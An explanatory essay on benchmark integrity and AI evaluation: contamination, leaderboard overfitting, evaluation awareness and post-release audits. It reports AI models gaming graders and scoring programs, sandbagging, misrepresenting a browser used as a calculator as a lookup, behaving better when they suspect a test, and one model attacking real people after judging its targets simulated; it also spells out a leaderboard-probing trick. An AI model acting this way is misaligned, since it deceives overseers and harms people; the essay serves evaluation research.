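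In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch says OpenAI agreed, only verbally, not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but outsiders can't check. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on a promise, but 50 is a small sample. If a model solves half of those problems, its score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a large unfair advantage on the other problems would stand out.

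ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks, has stricter rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* describes three sets of tasks. Anyone can use the public set, while only a few trusted parties can see the private one, which decides a prize competition. The foundation tests leading commercial models on a third set, which it calls semi-private because it has to send the tasks to the developers' servers. It requires each developer to agree not to keep any of the data, but it accepts that some may leak and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

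The foundation also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over time, some of the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model gets close to full marks on both sets. The public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in the first version of ARC-AGI, about as hard in the second and harder in the third, so when the foundation verifies an outside submission, it accepts a gap of up to 10 points on the first version, 3 on the second and 15 on the third.

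Comparing an old test with a fresh one can be misleading if the two differ in difficulty. Two Chinese models did worse on altered programming tasks, for example, but those tasks may have been harder than the originals. Fresh questions are still the best check on memorised answers, but someone should also give both versions to people to see whether one is harder.

### How repeated attempts leak the answers

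A test can leak even if no outsider sees the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem on Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions. Entrants submit a list of answers, receive a score, and can then adjust their answers and try again. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits many lists of random answers. Each list will get about 500 right, give or take 16. The entrant can reverse every answer in any list that scores below 500, so that it scores above 500, and then combine all the lists by majority vote. With 100 lists, the combined answers will be about 60 percent correct, and with 1,000 lists, about 79 percent. On new questions, the entrant would still get only half right.

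Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows entrants a new score only when it beats their previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise the site repeats the old score. It also rounds every displayed score to a multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and an entrant's first random list scored 50 percent. The next list must score above 55 percent to produce a new number, and a random list does that less than once in a thousand tries, so the entrant can no longer tell which lists were slightly better than chance.

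On an ordinary leaderboard, the largest possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. With the Ladder and a test of n questions, it is at most proportional to

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst error by 10 but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 26 percent. With the Ladder, however, an entrant who really improves by 2 points learns nothing from the site.

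These are worst cases. In the one real competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, entrants had done little to exploit the leaderboard, and the Ladder's rankings were much like Kaggle's. The Ladder works less well if one entrant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

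AI developers can submit many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The ARC Prize Foundation tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. Colombia eventually restricted feedback too, when it stopped municipalities from calculating provisional scores.

### Does hiding the scoring rule help?

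METR caught o3 cheating far more often on tasks where it could read the whole scoring program. This supports keeping the program away from the model during the test, but it doesn't settle whether evaluators should keep their scoring methods secret from the public. Evaluators can describe how a scoring program compares answers without revealing the answers it contains.

Epoch publishes FrontierMath's instructions and code while keeping most of the problems private. The model has to submit a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Being told this format doesn't help it find the right answer. Disclosure is riskier when the scoring rule rewards something only loosely related to quality. If a developer knows that an AI judge gives higher scores to long answers, it can train its model to write them. A researcher could measure how much disclosure matters by giving the same model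 the same tasks with and without a description of the scoring.

Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark. Epoch had announced FrontierMath in November 2024, so companies had been comparing scores on a badly flawed test for about a year and a half. Outside mathematicians could have checked only the few public problems.

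Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it, though. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also came about 18 months after the benchmark's release, even though the tasks were public. But anyone could have done that audit, whereas only Epoch and OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath.

Some tests don't need secrecy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had solved them by August 2026, so no model could have memorised the answers. Epoch publishes the problems and all its code. A model passes by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch uses a checker designed to withstand attempts at cheating. With one attempt per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in extra attempts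 with larger budgets, but Epoch left those out of the official score.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI, all after the tested models' training data ended. For later models, Epoch plans to ignore any problem that somebody had solved before the model's training data ended. The benchmark will shrink, but it should stay fair. This design only suits questions with an unknown answer that a computer can verify, so it can't test whether a model will behave well with customers, which nobody can prove.

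### Can evaluators hide the fact that it's a test?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

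Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43 percent, but it measures something narrower. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to count the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a figure of 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

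Tests are so easy to recognise partly because they don't look much like ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared records of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations and several kinds of test. They showed each record to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They also used AI monitors to search GPT-5.2's original reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test or was considering how people were overseeing it.

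| Source of the records | Copy says it's a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Tests for secret scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public programming test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
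| MonorepoBench (private programming test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The two private tests were about as recognisable as the public one. Keeping questions out of the training data stops a model from remembering the answers, but the model can still recognise the test by its format. The first column counts what a copy of GPT-5.2 could recognise when asked, but the model may not have been thinking about it during the test.

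### Why does awareness weaken a good result?

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99 percent of test cases and 5 percent of real ones, it will misbehave in 0.1 percent of test cases and 9.5 percent of real ones. The test would understate the real rate by a factor of 95. Evaluators therefore need to know how suspicion affects the model's behaviour as well as how common it is, because if it had no effect, the test would be accurate however often the model suspected one.

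Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. The suppressed features may have had other functions too, so the experiment doesn't show that reduced awareness alone caused the increase in misbehaviour.

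peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

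*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was looking for substantially improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose.

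These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the line that made Fable 5.2 cheat less also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model's results may depend on whether it knows which behaviour earns a good mark, much as Indonesian families had to guess which possessions counted against them. If so, hiding a test's purpose matters more than hiding the test itself. But a model that gets better at guessing that purpose will look safer even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

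Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, and newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being in a test.

A bad result is more informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often convinced itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

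Tests of dangerous abilities have the reverse problem. A low score is the reassuring result, and a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly. O'Brien calls this sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*. An evaluator who sees a high score can be fairly sure that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean only that the model didn't try.

Anthropic tries to train Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Under the company's principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences could be real. For outsiders to check whether this has worked, Anthropic would have to publish how much Claude's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and cheema complains that the company's latest report gives neither the size nor the direction of the change.

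### Tests drawn from real use

Williams and colleagues suggest building tests from a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model. They remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

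This design also lets a developer make a forecast and check it after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model came out. Across GPT-5 releases, 13 kinds of forbidden content changed in frequency by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall for 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of deliberately difficult prompts.

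The exact frequencies were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers blame differences between the simulated and real software more than changes in what people asked.

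That miss is also the best argument for audits after release. OpenAI discovered it by running the same graders on real conversations, and no pre-release test could have replaced that check. An audit comes too late to prevent the first cases, but it gives the developer a record of how reliable its tests are. Neither method is much use for very rare disasters. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million will probably miss it.

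Outsiders seldom have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried to forecast failures using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is still useful for telling common failures from rare ones. For failures connected with tools and longer tasks, the average error was about 37 times larger. WildChat is therefore a poor substitute in the area where AI use is growing fastest, and an outside evaluator would need newer data from the developers.

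OpenAI has also built tests from its own models' failures. It says models that improved on these tests later behaved more safely in real use. But OpenAI rebuilt its other safeguards around the same time, so we can't tell how much the tests contributed.

### Several measures and outside testers

Using several different tests makes it harder for a developer to look good by preparing for just one. It also reveals strengths and weaknesses that a single number hides. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall and mathematics indexes but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Training heavily for one test would produce a similar pattern, so an uneven profile is a reason to look closer but not proof of gaming.

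Agreement between tests can mislead too. Sheahan and Carroll had an AI judge look for any misbehaviour in replies to WildChat messages by various companies' models. They compared the results with those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. That could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts how it would act in a crisis. More worryingly, it could mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failings, such as making things up. In that case, Petri adds little information about the rare dangers it was designed to find.

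The best evidence for using independent testers still comes from New York, where inflated exam marks almost vanished once teachers stopped marking their own school's papers. AI evaluation has no evidence as convincing. An outside tester often depends on the developer for access and sometimes for money, as Epoch did with OpenAI. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that outside evaluators need lasting, deep access inside developers. They could then check whether training had rewarded a model for undermining its developers and whether the model had tried to do so in internal use. An ordinary test can't establish either. Apollo would presumably do some of this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also become reluctant to criticise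 it.

### Should evaluators publish their tests?

The ARC Prize Foundation argues for privacy because ARC-AGI is meant to measure how a system handles new tasks, and tasks are no longer new once they are public. Developers also have a reason to want private tests, since they can't use a leaked test to check whether their own model has improved. Privacy matters most for questions with short answers that a model could memorise, and least for tasks like the Erdős problems.

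The case for disclosure is that a score is only as reliable as the questions behind it. A researcher who can't read FrontierMath can't discover that an official answer is wrong. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice expects developers to evaluate their most advanced models with high scientific rigour, use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and leave a safety margin for whatever the tests may miss. Regulators can hardly judge a test's rigour from its score alone, so they need to see the questions too.

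Evaluators can disclose some parts of a test and keep others secret, which gives both sides much of what they want. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its code, some of its tasks and the models' attempts at those tasks. Three academics review its methods, though not each result. AISI said in June 2026 that it was releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations. An evaluator could also let a few outside experts check the hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement, then publish all the questions once it replaces the test. Each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely, but a few careful readers might have found FrontierMath's errors much sooner.

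Some secrecy can't be justified as a way to protect an evaluation. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could reveal that OpenAI was involved in FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know, although telling them would not have helped any model answer a question.
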